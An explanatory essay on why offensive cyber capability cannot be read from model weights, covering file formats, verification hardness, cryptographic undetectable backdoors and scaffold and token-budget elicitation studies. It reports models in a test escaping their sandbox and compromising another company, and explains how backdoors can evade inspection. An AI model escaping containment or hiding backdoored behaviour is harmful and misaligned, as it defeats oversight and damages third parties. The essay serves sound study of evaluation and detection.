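# Why offensive cyber capability cannot be read from frontier model weights

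## What a weights file contains and what has to be determined

A large language model is a neural network, a program built from many simple arithmetic units, that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Training adjusts the numbers inside those units until the predictions are good. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a widely used textbook, calls these numbers parameters and divides them into weights, which multiply a unit's inputs, and biases, which are added to the result. People commonly use "weights" for both. The largest models have trillions of parameters.

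Some of these models can now break into computer systems. In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI disclosed that models taking an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment, used a previously unknown flaw and compromised systems at another company, Hugging Face. Carter Musheno describes the episode in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A government that obtained a rival's model file would want to know how good the model is at attacking software. At present nobody can tell by looking through the file, so people find out by running the model with tools, instructions and a budget.

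### What is in the file

Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, so anyone may download and run its weights. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in 93 layers and a 4-bit number format, so each stored number is one of sixteen codes. A user's copy of the repository holds the weights in 96 files of around 17 gigabytes each, or roughly 1.6 terabytes in all.

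According to the format's documentation on docs.rs, the first eight bytes of each file give the length of a header. The header lists every array of numbers by name, with its number type, shape and position in the file. The documentation's example is a 1 × 16 × 256 array of 16-bit numbers, which holds 4,096 numbers in 8,192 bytes. The numbers themselves follow the header, end to end. Hugging Face designed the format to hold only numerical data, and according to PyTorch's *Safetensors* page, it has no executable content. A weights file therefore has no instructions for an analyst to follow, as there would be in a piece of malware.

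The weights can't be used without some other files. Moonshot AI's *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct-0905*, a copy of an earlier model, lists a configuration file, a template for laying out conversations and some generation settings alongside 62 numbered weight files. The configuration file records the architecture, which determines how many layers there are and which array multiplies which. An outsider can learn a few things from the architecture and size, chiefly about running costs. A model also needs its tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a number. Kimi K3 has a vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens, and without the tokenizer its output would be a choice among that many unlabelled positions.

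### From prompt to output

The tokenizer converts a prompt, the text a user gives the model, into a sequence of token numbers. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) describe the steps that follow in a transformer, the standard architecture for language models. An embedding matrix turns each token number into a vector, a list of numbers that had 512 entries in the original transformer. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector, and a feedforward step then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, another matrix produces a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities.

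Each run of the model from input to output is called a forward pass and yields one token. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, the model is given the prompt "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the" as the next word. The software draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again. A reply of a thousand tokens therefore takes about a thousand forward passes.

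The numbers that arise along the way are activations. They are temporary and differ from one input to the next, whereas the weights stay fixed. The field's vocabulary does not make this easy to keep straight. To settle how much token *i* should draw on an earlier token *j*, the attention step computes

α<sub>ij</sub> = softmax( (x<sub>i</sub>W<sup>Q</sup>) · (x<sub>j</sub>W<sup>K</sup>) / √d<sub>k</sub> )

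where x<sub>i</sub> and x<sub>j</sub> are the vectors of the two tokens, W<sup>Q</sup> and W<sup>K</sup> are matrices from the file, and d<sub>k</sub> is the length of the vectors under comparison. Researchers often call the α values "attention weights", but nobody will find them in the file. W<sup>Q</sup> and W<sup>K</sup> are the same whether the prompt is a poem or a thousand lines of code. The α values exist only once there is a prompt.

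Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so which weights it uses depends on the input. Its layers contain 896 alternative feedforward blocks, called experts, and the model routes each token to 16 of them. By Moonshot's figures, 104 billion of the 2.8 trillion parameters, under 4 per cent, are active for any one token.

### A network small enough to work by hand

The feedforward step is simple enough to do with a pencil. Jurafsky and Martin (2024) work through a network, taken from an earlier textbook by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues, that has two inputs, two hidden units and one output. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a bias and applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero:

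h<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>)
h<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 1)
y = ReLU(h<sub>1</sub> − 2h<sub>2</sub>)

The weights file for this network lists each unit's two weights followed by its bias, nine numbers in all: 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, −1, 1, −2, 0. Reading the list gives no obvious clue to what the network does. Putting the four combinations of 0 and 1 through the formulas makes it easier to see.

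| x<sub>1</sub> | x<sub>2</sub> | h<sub>1</sub> | h<sub>2</sub> | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. This function is called "exclusive or", or XOR. The h<sub>1</sub> and h<sub>2</sub> columns contain activations, which change from row to row while the nine weights stay the same.

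Changing −2 to −1 makes the last row 2 − 1 = 1, so the network computes ordinary "or". The −2 makes the "or" exclusive only because of what the other weights do to the inputs first.

Conversely, two files can look unrelated and compute the same function. Swapping the two hidden units changes the file to 1, 1, −1, 1, 1, 0, −2, 1, 0 but leaves every output the same. Doubling the weights going into h<sub>1</sub> and halving the one coming out also changes no output. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such reorderings across the common types of network, including attention layers. The number of possible reorderings grows very fast with the number of units. Moonshot lists a hidden width of 3,072 units for each of Kimi K3's experts, and the number of ways to order 3,072 units has more than 9,000 digits.

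Weights may still be readable in principle. A reader could have worked out what this network does from its formulas, without running it or using the table. If *s* = x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub>, the formulas give y = *s* for *s* between 0 and 1, y = 2 − *s* for *s* between 1 and 2, and y = 0 everywhere else. This determines the output for every possible input, not just the four in the table. What x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> stand for, perhaps two light switches, still can't be determined from the nine numbers. It is an open question whether anything comparable is possible with 2.8 trillion numbers.

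Replacing −2 with −1 in the same small network is a crude picture of fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples. Engineers often prefer to leave the original weights alone and train a small set of extra ones, called an adapter, to use with them. Extra weights can also hide a backdoor, a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. For example, we could give the network a third hidden unit, h<sub>3</sub> = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> − 2), and add 5h<sub>3</sub> to the sum inside the output unit. When each input is 0 or 1, the new unit gives zero, so the table does not change. But inputs of 2 and 1 now give 4, where the original network gives 0. Tests of the four ordinary inputs would miss this backdoor, but it is visible in the formulas. Such gaps in testing are one reason researchers keep trying to read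 weights.

### What offensive cyber capability measures

Offensive cyber capability means how reliably, and at what cost, a model with its scaffold completes tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. Unlike XOR, which a four-row table defines completely, this capability has no such table, so evaluators have to measure it on examples. The scaffold, or harness, is the software that gives the model tools, memory, repeated attempts and instructions. It matters because a forward pass only produces a token. When a model "runs a command", the scaffold picks the command out of the model's text, executes it and pastes the result into the next prompt.

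A capability result therefore has the form

success rate = f(weights, scaffold, tasks, budget)

and the file supplies only the weights. Take the budget alone. Suppose that a model succeeds at some task in one attempt out of ten. If the attempts are independent, ten of them give a chance of 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, about 65 per cent, of at least one success. Nobody can say whether this model's capability is 10 per cent or 65 per cent until someone states the budget, and the larger figure is often the relevant one, since an attacker can usually tell straight away whether an exploit worked.

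Moonshot's footnotes to its *Kimi K3* results name the harness used for most of the coding tests. The choice hardly mattered on one of them, DeepSWE, where the model scored 67.5 with Moonshot's own harness and 67.3 with another. But Musheno, in the CSIS primer, finds that performance generally varies substantially with prompts, tools, scaffolds, time and the user's expertise. Refusals also affect scores. When Moonshot ran a competitor, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on a coding benchmark that includes security tasks, 10 of the 80 tasks triggered that model's cyber safeguards, so the score reflects both what the model can do and what OpenAI allows. Evaluators try to get a model to show the most it can do through prompting, scaffolding, more attempts or further training, which they call elicitation. They can't try everything, so a measured score is a lower bound on the model's capability.

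The best score that any scaffold could get out of a set of weights depends on which scaffolds are allowed. A scaffold is software, and someone could write one that already contains the exploits, in which case the weights would contribute nothing. The definition therefore has to limit the scaffold, so the score doesn't belong to the weights file alone. If the scaffold, tasks and budget are fixed, any lasting difference between two models comes from their weights and the small files that go with them. In that sense the weights determine the result, though it may or may not be possible to work it out from them without doing the run.

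### Static inspection, white-box access and black-box access

Much of the disagreement about reading capability from weights comes from confusing different kinds of investigation. Static inspection means examining the weights without running the model. White-box access means being able to run the model and also see its weights and activations. Black-box access means being able to run the model but see only its outputs, as when someone uses an online chatbot. Most current third-party evaluations also use black-box access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

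The definition of white-box access varies between papers. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) includes the ability to fine-tune the model, and uses "grey-box" for a lower level of access in which investigators see only some of the internals. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), which covers investigations after an accident or attack, also requires the training data and training configuration for white-box access. Under that definition, someone who has downloaded all the weights of an open-weight model but not its training data does not have white-box access.

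It is reasonable to believe that a state with the weights and enough computers knows what a model can do, because it can run the model and test it. This does not imply that the state could learn the same thing by inspecting the weights. Conversely, a rival with only a paid account can measure much of a model's skill, within the limits set by its safeguards, without seeing the weights. When researchers announce that they have found a concept or plan inside a model, they have generally recorded activations while the model was processing text. That is white-box work, and it does not show that the file alone would have been enough.

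*Expanding External Access* reports, citing earlier work, that black-box methods have proved unreliable for detecting backdoors, a weakness the toy backdoor example also showed. The practical case for static inspection is therefore strongest when running the model is too expensive or when an investigator has reason to distrust its behavior under test.

### Why a rival state would want to know

Deterrence gives states a reason to ask whether offensive skill can be read from a model's weights. A secret capability deters nobody, because the other side has to believe it exists. With many weapons, a government can hold a test for foreign observers. Cyber capabilities are harder to demonstrate, since a successful attack usually depends on a flaw the defender has not noticed, and a demonstration reveals the flaw so that the defender can repair it. A model that can keep finding new flaws loses less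 from a demonstration than a single exploit does, but the display would still alert defenders and might lead them to search their own systems with their own models. The owner would like others to believe in the capability without a demonstration, and a rival would like to know about it before an attack. If offensive skill could be read from the weights, a rival with a copy could learn of it without a demonstration or an attack.

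Two questions follow. Can anyone read weights for this purpose now? And if not, could better methods make it possible later?

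## What theory says about deducing behaviour from weights

People use several mathematical results to argue that nobody can deduce a model's behaviour from its weights. The mathematics is sound, but most of the results either prove less than people think or apply to something other than a rival's model file. Writers on AI safety often cite a computer science theorem that seems to prove that nobody can ever deduce a program's behaviour from its text, which would make it pointless to look for better ways to read weights. Other arguments rest on how much computation it takes to check neural networks, on the many ways of writing down the same network, and on cryptography.

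### Rice's theorem

Under Rice's theorem (1953), if some programs have a certain behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether the program has it (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*). The theorem covers whether a program can find a flaw in a web server, because that is a fact about behaviour. It does not cover facts about the text, such as the number of layers in a weights file.

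The proof starts from the halting problem, Alan Turing's 1936 result that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, apply the usual argument to AI models. Suppose an inspector had a checker that could always tell whether a program finds flaws. For any program M, we could write a new program that runs M, ignores the result, and then behaves like a known flaw-finder. The new program finds flaws if M stops, but finds nothing if M runs for ever, because it never reaches the second stage. Running the checker on the new program would therefore tell us whether M stops, which Turing proved no algorithm can do for every M.

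This result depends on the words "for every program". Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, call it a misreading to conclude that nobody can prove anything about a particular program. Engineers who verify software look for an invariant, a condition that holds when the program starts, stays true after every step, and rules out the bad outcome. Proving these three properties covers every run, even if there are infinitely many. The XOR network in the previous section allowed something similar, since its formulas gave the output for every possible input.

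Rice's theorem does not favour running a program over reading it, either. Someone who watches a program run for a week without stopping still does not know whether it will stop. Running does have an advantage for one kind of claim, which Kang and Kim describe in connection with the Hugging Face breach. A single working exploit proves that a system has a flaw, but no finite list of failed attacks proves that it has none. (In their title, Σ<sub>1</sub> stands for "there is one" and Π<sub>1</sub> for "there is none".) Kang and Kim prove that, for any computable way of proposing attacks, however clever, and any computable rule for giving up, there are infinitely many flawed programs on which the search ends without finding a flaw.

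Test scores give only a lower bound on a model's skill. A method of reading weights would be most valuable if it could give an upper bound.

### Finite networks and the agents built from them

Rice's theorem applies to programs with unlimited memory, which a neural network doesn't have. A forward pass does a fixed amount of arithmetic and always ends. Melo and colleagues point out that an input of L bits has 2<sup>L</sup> possible values, so an inspector with enough time could test them all. The network's behaviour is therefore decidable. Testing every input is still infeasible, because with Kimi K3's vocabulary of about 160,000 tokens there are more than 10<sup>520</sup> different prompts of exactly 100 tokens.

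The difficulty returns once a scaffold surrounds the model. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that a single transformer with finite precision can't even do arithmetic on expressions of every length, because its information about word positions eventually repeats and small attention values round to zero. But they also prove that an agent built from such transformers, with a memory, simple tools and a loop, can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can, and so can run any algorithm. Schuurmans (2023), in *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, had shown something similar for an existing model, Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B. Alone, a deterministic language model with bounded input is equivalent to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. Schuurmans gave Flan-U-PaLM an external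 memory that it could read and write, and it exactly simulated a universal Turing machine using only prompts, with no change to its weights.

So the same file can fall inside or outside Rice's theorem, depending on the software around it. Melo and colleagues observe that a counter which stops the agent after a set number of steps makes its behaviour decidable, which puts the problem outside the theorem. Cyber evaluations always have some limit of this kind, on attempts, tokens or hours, so running a given model and scaffold on a task is guaranteed to show whether they complete it within that limit. If the model picks its words at random, repeated runs estimate how often it succeeds. Rice's theorem has no bearing on whether there is a quicker way to find out without running the model.

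Gumbau Mezquita argues that no algorithm can certify the safety of a highly general AI infallibly, completely and tractably, and that engineering cannot remove this conflict between generality and certification. His theorems concern a universal verifier and systems that keep rewriting themselves. He accepts that a verifier could deal with one fixed, finite system at one moment, and a rival's copy of a weights file is such a system. The remaining question is whether verifying it would be tractable, which depends on how much computation it would take.

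### What it costs to verify a finite network

Verifying a neural network means deciding whether any input in a specified set leads to an output in another specified set. For an image classifier, the inputs might be all slightly altered versions of one photograph, and the outputs all the wrong labels. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites the basic result, which Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017: verification is NP-complete for networks that use ReLU, the function from the XOR example. Anyone can quickly check a proposed input by running the network. But every known method for finding such an input, or ruling one out, has a running time that grows exponentially in the worst case, and most computer scientists think no method avoids this.

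The difficulty comes from ReLU, which makes each unit either on or off. Once we fix which units are on, the network reduces to linear algebra and the question becomes easy. But with *n* units there may be 2<sup>n</sup> on-off patterns to check. The XOR network has three units and so eight conceivable patterns, though only four ever occur. A network of 300 units has about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup> conceivable patterns.

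Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) prove in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that verification is NP-complete even for networks with only four units in each layer. They also study what happens when such a network is applied repeatedly to its own output. If the number of steps is limited and the limit is written as one mark per step, the problem stays NP-complete. If the limit is written in binary, the problem becomes NEXP-complete, which is harder, because twenty binary digits can specify a million steps. With no limit, the problem is undecidable. An agent also applies one model repeatedly, but with a transformer and outside tools in the loop, so these results apply to agents only by analogy.

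For transformers the results are worse. The simplest question of this type is whether a given transformer accepts any text at all. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that this is undecidable for the idealised transformers of theoretical work. For the fixed-width arithmetic that real hardware uses, it is decidable but can take exponential time or more. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that the question is EXPSPACE-complete for a standard simplified transformer, so under the usual assumptions every algorithm needs doubly exponential time in the worst case. Deciding whether two transformers accept the same texts is just as hard. These questions are hard because a small transformer can describe a great deal of behaviour. A transformer whose size grows only polynomially with a number N can count up to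 2<sup>2<sup>N</sup></sup>, which for N = 10 has 309 digits.

Interpretability researchers often look instead for a circuit, a small part of a network that accounts for some behaviour by itself. Finding the smallest circuit can be as hard as verification. Suppose a network's output, like that of the XOR network, is never negative. The smallest circuit that agrees with the network on every permitted input is empty exactly when the network outputs zero on all of them. A method that always found the smallest circuit would therefore also decide whether any permitted input gives a positive output, which is a verification question. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), by Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham, is about how hard it is to find circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cites it, is about finding circuits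 automatically with provable guarantees. Such guarantees are possible when researchers ask for less than the smallest circuit over all inputs.

### Worst cases and the networks that training produces

These are all worst-case results, meaning that any method that is always right will be very slow on some networks. Großmann notes that they do not make every restricted system or property hard to verify. The proofs also rely on unusual networks. Bournez and colleagues build networks that imitate a Turing machine. In the proof by Bergsträßer and colleagues, the shortest text that the transformer accepts can be doubly exponentially long, so nobody could enter it, and it would not matter to a rival who wants to know whether a model can exploit software.

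Practical verification tools already exist, including Reluplex, Marabou and α,β-CROWN. *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, explains how their designers deal with the hardness result. Ideally, a tool would never certify a bad network, always certify a good one, and always finish in reasonable time. Since designers can't have all three, they give one up. Early tools could take unreasonably long, which was tolerable for small networks. Many later ones calculate a range that is certain to contain every possible output. If the range avoids the forbidden region, the network passes. If it doesn't, the network may still be fine, but the result is inconclusive.

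Verification tools need a specification, and writing one for offensive cyber capability may be a bigger obstacle than the computing time. "No image in this box gets the wrong label" translates into a few inequalities, but there is no comparable formula for "writes an exploit that works". One could define success as a break-in when the model's output is run against a particular target program. The tool would then have to verify the model, the scaffold and the target together over many steps, which is the case where computing time grows fastest.

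None of this proves that trained networks are easy to read. Training might tend to produce orderly networks or tangled ones. Superposition, the packing of several concepts into the same units, is some evidence of tangling, and the section on interpretability covers it. Only experiments on trained networks can settle which kind training tends to produce, because hardness theorems leave the question open. An inspector who would accept an estimate that is usually right also needs much less than verification.

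### Many files for one function

The previous section showed that swapping the two hidden units of the XOR network changes the file but not the function. The general rule is easy to prove. Take a layer of *n* hidden units with input weights W<sub>1</sub>, biases b and output weights W<sub>2</sub>, so that the network computes W<sub>2</sub> ReLU(W<sub>1</sub>x + b). Let P be a matrix that puts the units in a different order, and P<sup>−1</sup> the matrix that restores the old order. ReLU treats each unit separately, so it makes no difference whether the reordering comes before or after it:

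W<sub>2</sub>P<sup>−1</sup> ReLU(PW<sub>1</sub>x + Pb) = W<sub>2</sub>P<sup>−1</sup>P ReLU(W<sub>1</sub>x + b) = W<sub>2</sub> ReLU(W<sub>1</sub>x + b)

The new file contains PW<sub>1</sub>, Pb and W<sub>2</sub>P<sup>−1</sup> and computes the same function. The *n* units can be ordered in *n*! ways, and each order gives a different file as long as no two units are identical.

In the previous section's three-unit network with a toy backdoor, each hidden unit has input weights 1 and 1, so the 3! = 6 files made by reordering the units differ only in the order of the biases and output weights.

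| Order of units in the file | Hidden biases | Output weights |
|---|---|---|
| h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub>, h<sub>3</sub> | 0, −1, −2 | 1, −2, 5 |
| h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>3</sub>, h<sub>2</sub> | 0, −2, −1 | 1, 5, −2 |
| h<sub>2</sub>, h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>3</sub> | −1, 0, −2 | −2, 1, 5 |
| h<sub>2</sub>, h<sub>3</sub>, h<sub>1</sub> | −1, −2, 0 | −2, 5, 1 |
| h<sub>3</sub>, h<sub>1</sub>, h<sub>2</sub> | −2, 0, −1 | 5, 1, −2 |
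| h<sub>3</sub>, h<sub>2</sub>, h<sub>1</sub> | −2, −1, 0 | 5, −2, 1 |

The inputs 2 and 1 give 4 in every row. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 such files, one for each order of the units. Two layers of ten have about 13 trillion, because any order of one layer can go with any order of the other.

The position of a number in the file therefore means nothing by itself. The backdoor's 5 can be in any of the three output positions.

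But the obstacle is smaller than these huge counts suggest. Symmetry prevents a number-by-number comparison of two files, but it doesn't hide what a network computes. If we sort the units in the table by bias, with the largest first, all six files become the one in the top row. A computer can sort the 3,072 units of one of Kimi K3's experts in a fraction of a second. Networks from separate training runs are harder to compare because their units correspond only roughly, but Han and colleagues describe methods that match similar units across such networks, and others that read weights in ways that don't depend on the units' order. In one experiment, described in a later section, a language model could still read a small network's function after its hidden units were reordered.

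### Backdoors that inspection cannot find

The cryptographic results differ in assuming an opponent. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a customer who pays an untrustworthy company to train a classifier, such as one that approves or rejects loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change the decision on any application by altering the application very slightly. They call the backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can tell the tampered classifier from one trained honestly. A test is efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

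"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves two main results. The first applies to any classifier, but assumes the inspector can only query the model. If secure digital signatures exist, an inspector without the key can't efficiently find even one input on which the tampered and original versions differ. In the second, the inspector also has the full weights and the training data, and still can't efficiently detect the tampering. This result covers only two simple types of model, random Fourier features and random ReLU networks with one hidden layer. It relies on the assumed difficulty of certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) and about hidden patterns in random data.

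Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that in the Fourier-feature case someone without the key can produce such deceptive inputs more effectively than the person who holds it. Their own theorem covers deeper networks, and under it even an inspector with unlimited computing power gains almost nothing from the weights. But it requires a first layer of fixed random numbers that greatly compresses the input, later layers that neither stretch nor shrink differences too much, and whole-number inputs from a limited range. The secret lets its owner find pairs of very different inputs with unusually similar outputs. Untampered networks of this type also contain such pairs, but nobody can find them efficiently. An inspector can't detect the tampering from the weights because the main difference is in what the trainer knows.

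A 2024 result by Andis Draguns and colleagues concerns unelicitable backdoors in language models. As Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) summarise it in *Weight Oracles*, cryptography makes it possible to build a backdoor that no polynomial-time method can trigger without the secret. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), this holds for transformer language models even when the inspector has white-box access, but the backdoors are not fully undetectable. An inspector might therefore notice something odd in the weights but be unable to find out what it does. Bogdanov and colleagues also describe an extension of the undetectability results to language models, but it depends on a very heavy cryptographic tool and is far from practical.

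Like the dishonest company, an owner who prepares a file for inspection controls the training and knows the inspection is coming. For the types of model the theorems cover, passing the inspection would not show that the file was clean. Testing doesn't solve this, because the black-box theorem rules out detection by testers as well. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest checking the training instead, by having the trainer prove that it ran the agreed procedure with properly random numbers. This takes considerably more computation than the training alone, and it needs the owner's cooperation.

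The theorems show that someone could build such a model, but not that ordinary training produces one. A rival who copies a file that was never meant for inspection has less reason to expect a trap. Hiding a skill as broad as software exploitation is also very different from flipping a loan decision, and neither Goldwasser and colleagues nor Bogdanov and colleagues discuss it.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) is a partial reply. It considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels on its training examples, as most of those in the research literature on language models do. Kaneko argues that if training on labelled examples can teach a model the rule for when to misbehave, a defender with the same number of labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it either.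 Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two trigger rules that each depended on a secret. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together for the easier rule and both stayed at chance for the harder one. The defender needs examples of the trigger at work, which may be difficult to get. The proof also does not cover attackers who write the weights directly or control the randomness of the training, and an owner preparing its own weights file could do both.

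## Experiments that run the same weights in different ways

The theorems leave open how much of an ordinary trained model's skill someone could predict from its weights. Researchers can find out what such a prediction would have to cover by keeping the weights fixed and changing everything around them. In cyber tests, the measured skill often changes a great deal, so an inspector would have to predict more than one number.

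In an early example from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo was run on CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests in which a model has to discover and exploit software flaws. It at first exploited only 5 per cent of one common type of flaw. A project called Naptime then put the same model in a new scaffold, where it exploited 71 per cent of those flaws with one attempt at each, and all of them with several attempts (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024). Both 5 and 100 per cent are correct measurements of the same model. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, the paper that recounts these results, suggests that later models with more training as agents might depend less on scaffolds, but calls this prediction very uncertain.

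### Improving one agent for under $36

*Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) compared several such changes on a single model, Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters, run in an existing scaffold from New York University. The main tasks came from InterCode CTF, a collection of capture-the-flag challenges from a competition for high-school students. The solver must obtain a hidden piece of text, the flag, so it is clear whether an attempt succeeded. The study used 54 tasks for practice and 36 others for testing. With up to 20 rounds of interaction per attempt, the agent solved 58 per cent of the test tasks on an average attempt.

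They then varied five things. They allowed between 1 and 10 attempts at each task, and between 10 and 30 rounds within an attempt. They had the model revise its own instructions for a task after each failure. They also had it search for a better workflow, meaning the order in which the scaffold makes it plan, use tools and answer. Finally, they fine-tuned the model on 33 of its own successful practice runs, the only one of the five that changed the weights. No human expert or stronger model helped.

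Each method was limited to eight hours on one H100, a data-centre chip, at a rental cost of less than $36. Revising the instructions worked best, raising the score from 58 per cent to over 80, a relative gain of more than 40 per cent. Repetition also raised the score a lot. Neither method changes the weights.

The higher figure counts a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. When the model revised its instructions, each attempt built on the last failure, so Wei and colleagues simply counted the tasks it had solved within a given number of attempts. For plain repetition, they ran each task 12 times and asked how likely it was that *k* of those runs, picked at random, would include at least one success. If *c* of the 12 runs succeeded, the answer is

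pass@k = 1 − C(12 − c, k) / C(12, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. For a task that the model solved in 3 of its 12 runs, one attempt gives 25 per cent and five attempts give 1 − 126/792, or 84 per cent. Repetition helps most on tasks like this one, where the model is unreliable. It does nothing for tasks that the model always or never solves, so the gains shrink as the number of attempts grows. Extra rounds within an attempt also had limits, because the agent often got stuck issuing the same command again and again.

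Whether it is fair to count repeated attempts depends on the target. A model studying its own copy of a program can fail as often as its operator likes, but a model attacking a live system may lock itself out after a few mistakes, in which case the single-attempt figure is the relevant one. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend assessing the two situations separately, and the same weights would score differently in each.

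A version fine-tuned for five passes through the 33 examples beat the original model on the test tasks at every number of attempts. A version trained for ten passes did better on the practice tasks with one attempt but worse with many, because its attempts had become too similar. Which set of weights was more capable therefore depended on how many attempts the tester allowed.

The study tested one older model on 36 easy tasks, so each task accounts for almost three percentage points. The 40 per cent figure may not carry over to stronger models. Larger tests by the British government on much stronger models also found that the budget matters.

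### Token budgets on a 32-step attack

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models by having them attack simulated networks it has built, called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps from first reconnaissance to control of a small company's network. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. The range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so finishing it does not show that a model could break into a well-defended company. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives results from April 2026 for attempts of up to 100 million tokens. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Governments also run Chinese open-weight models in similar tests.

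Whether a model succeeds at all can depend on the token limit. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model finished The Last Ones on a budget below 30 million tokens. AISI tested some older models with a limit of 10 million. Under that limit, Mythos Preview would have scored 0 out of 10 with the same weights.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) plots success against tokens for shorter tasks as well. The researchers ran ten models, from OpenAI's o3 of April 2025 to a later version of Mythos Preview, on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Their scaffold was deliberately plain. It summarized earlier work when the text grew too long for the model to take in, and it told the model whether it had succeeded. Success rates for all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens.

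On The Last Ones, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues treat a curve as flat if it is rising by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens at the limit, which is less than 0.3 points for the last doubling (log<sub>10</sub> 2 is about 0.3). With five attempts at 32 steps each, one more step in one attempt adds 0.6 points, so a model counts as flat only if none of its attempts got any further between 50 and 100 million tokens. Two models met this condition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably because it was stuck at a low level and Mythos Preview probably because it was already completing most of the steps. The earlier version of Mythos Preview, which AISI tested in April, was still improving at 100 million.

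In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a study with the security company Irregular, a run limited to 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which is little for a government. About 8 per cent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate, so each further gain of the same size costs about twice as much as the last. The main expense comes from the number of tasks and repeated runs needed for a reliable estimate.

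Evaluators often express skill as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes with a given reliability. At 80 per cent reliability, AISI found that one recent model's horizon on cyber tasks was about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens and about 4 hours with 50 million. For the strongest models, the same increase raised the horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14. The larger budget also made measured progress look faster, with a trend about 60 per cent steeper for models of the past year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt with 2.5 million tokens, but solved the sixth on every attempt only after AISI had removed the limit.

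Larger token budgets don't always raise scores much. When McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the usual budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a software engineering test, scores rose by 0.3 percentage points. On HealthBench, a medical test, a budget hundreds of times the usual size also added only 0.3 points. According to AISI, extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying out an exploit. Agents can do this in offensive cyber work, so it is one of the areas where a score from a single budget is least informative.

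The way an evaluator divides the tokens also affects the score. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten shorter ones that used the same total number of tokens. The average score rose from 42 per cent with one attempt to 61 per cent with ten, when a question counted as solved if any attempt was correct. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the same change added only 3 points, and it lowered the score for three of the newest models.

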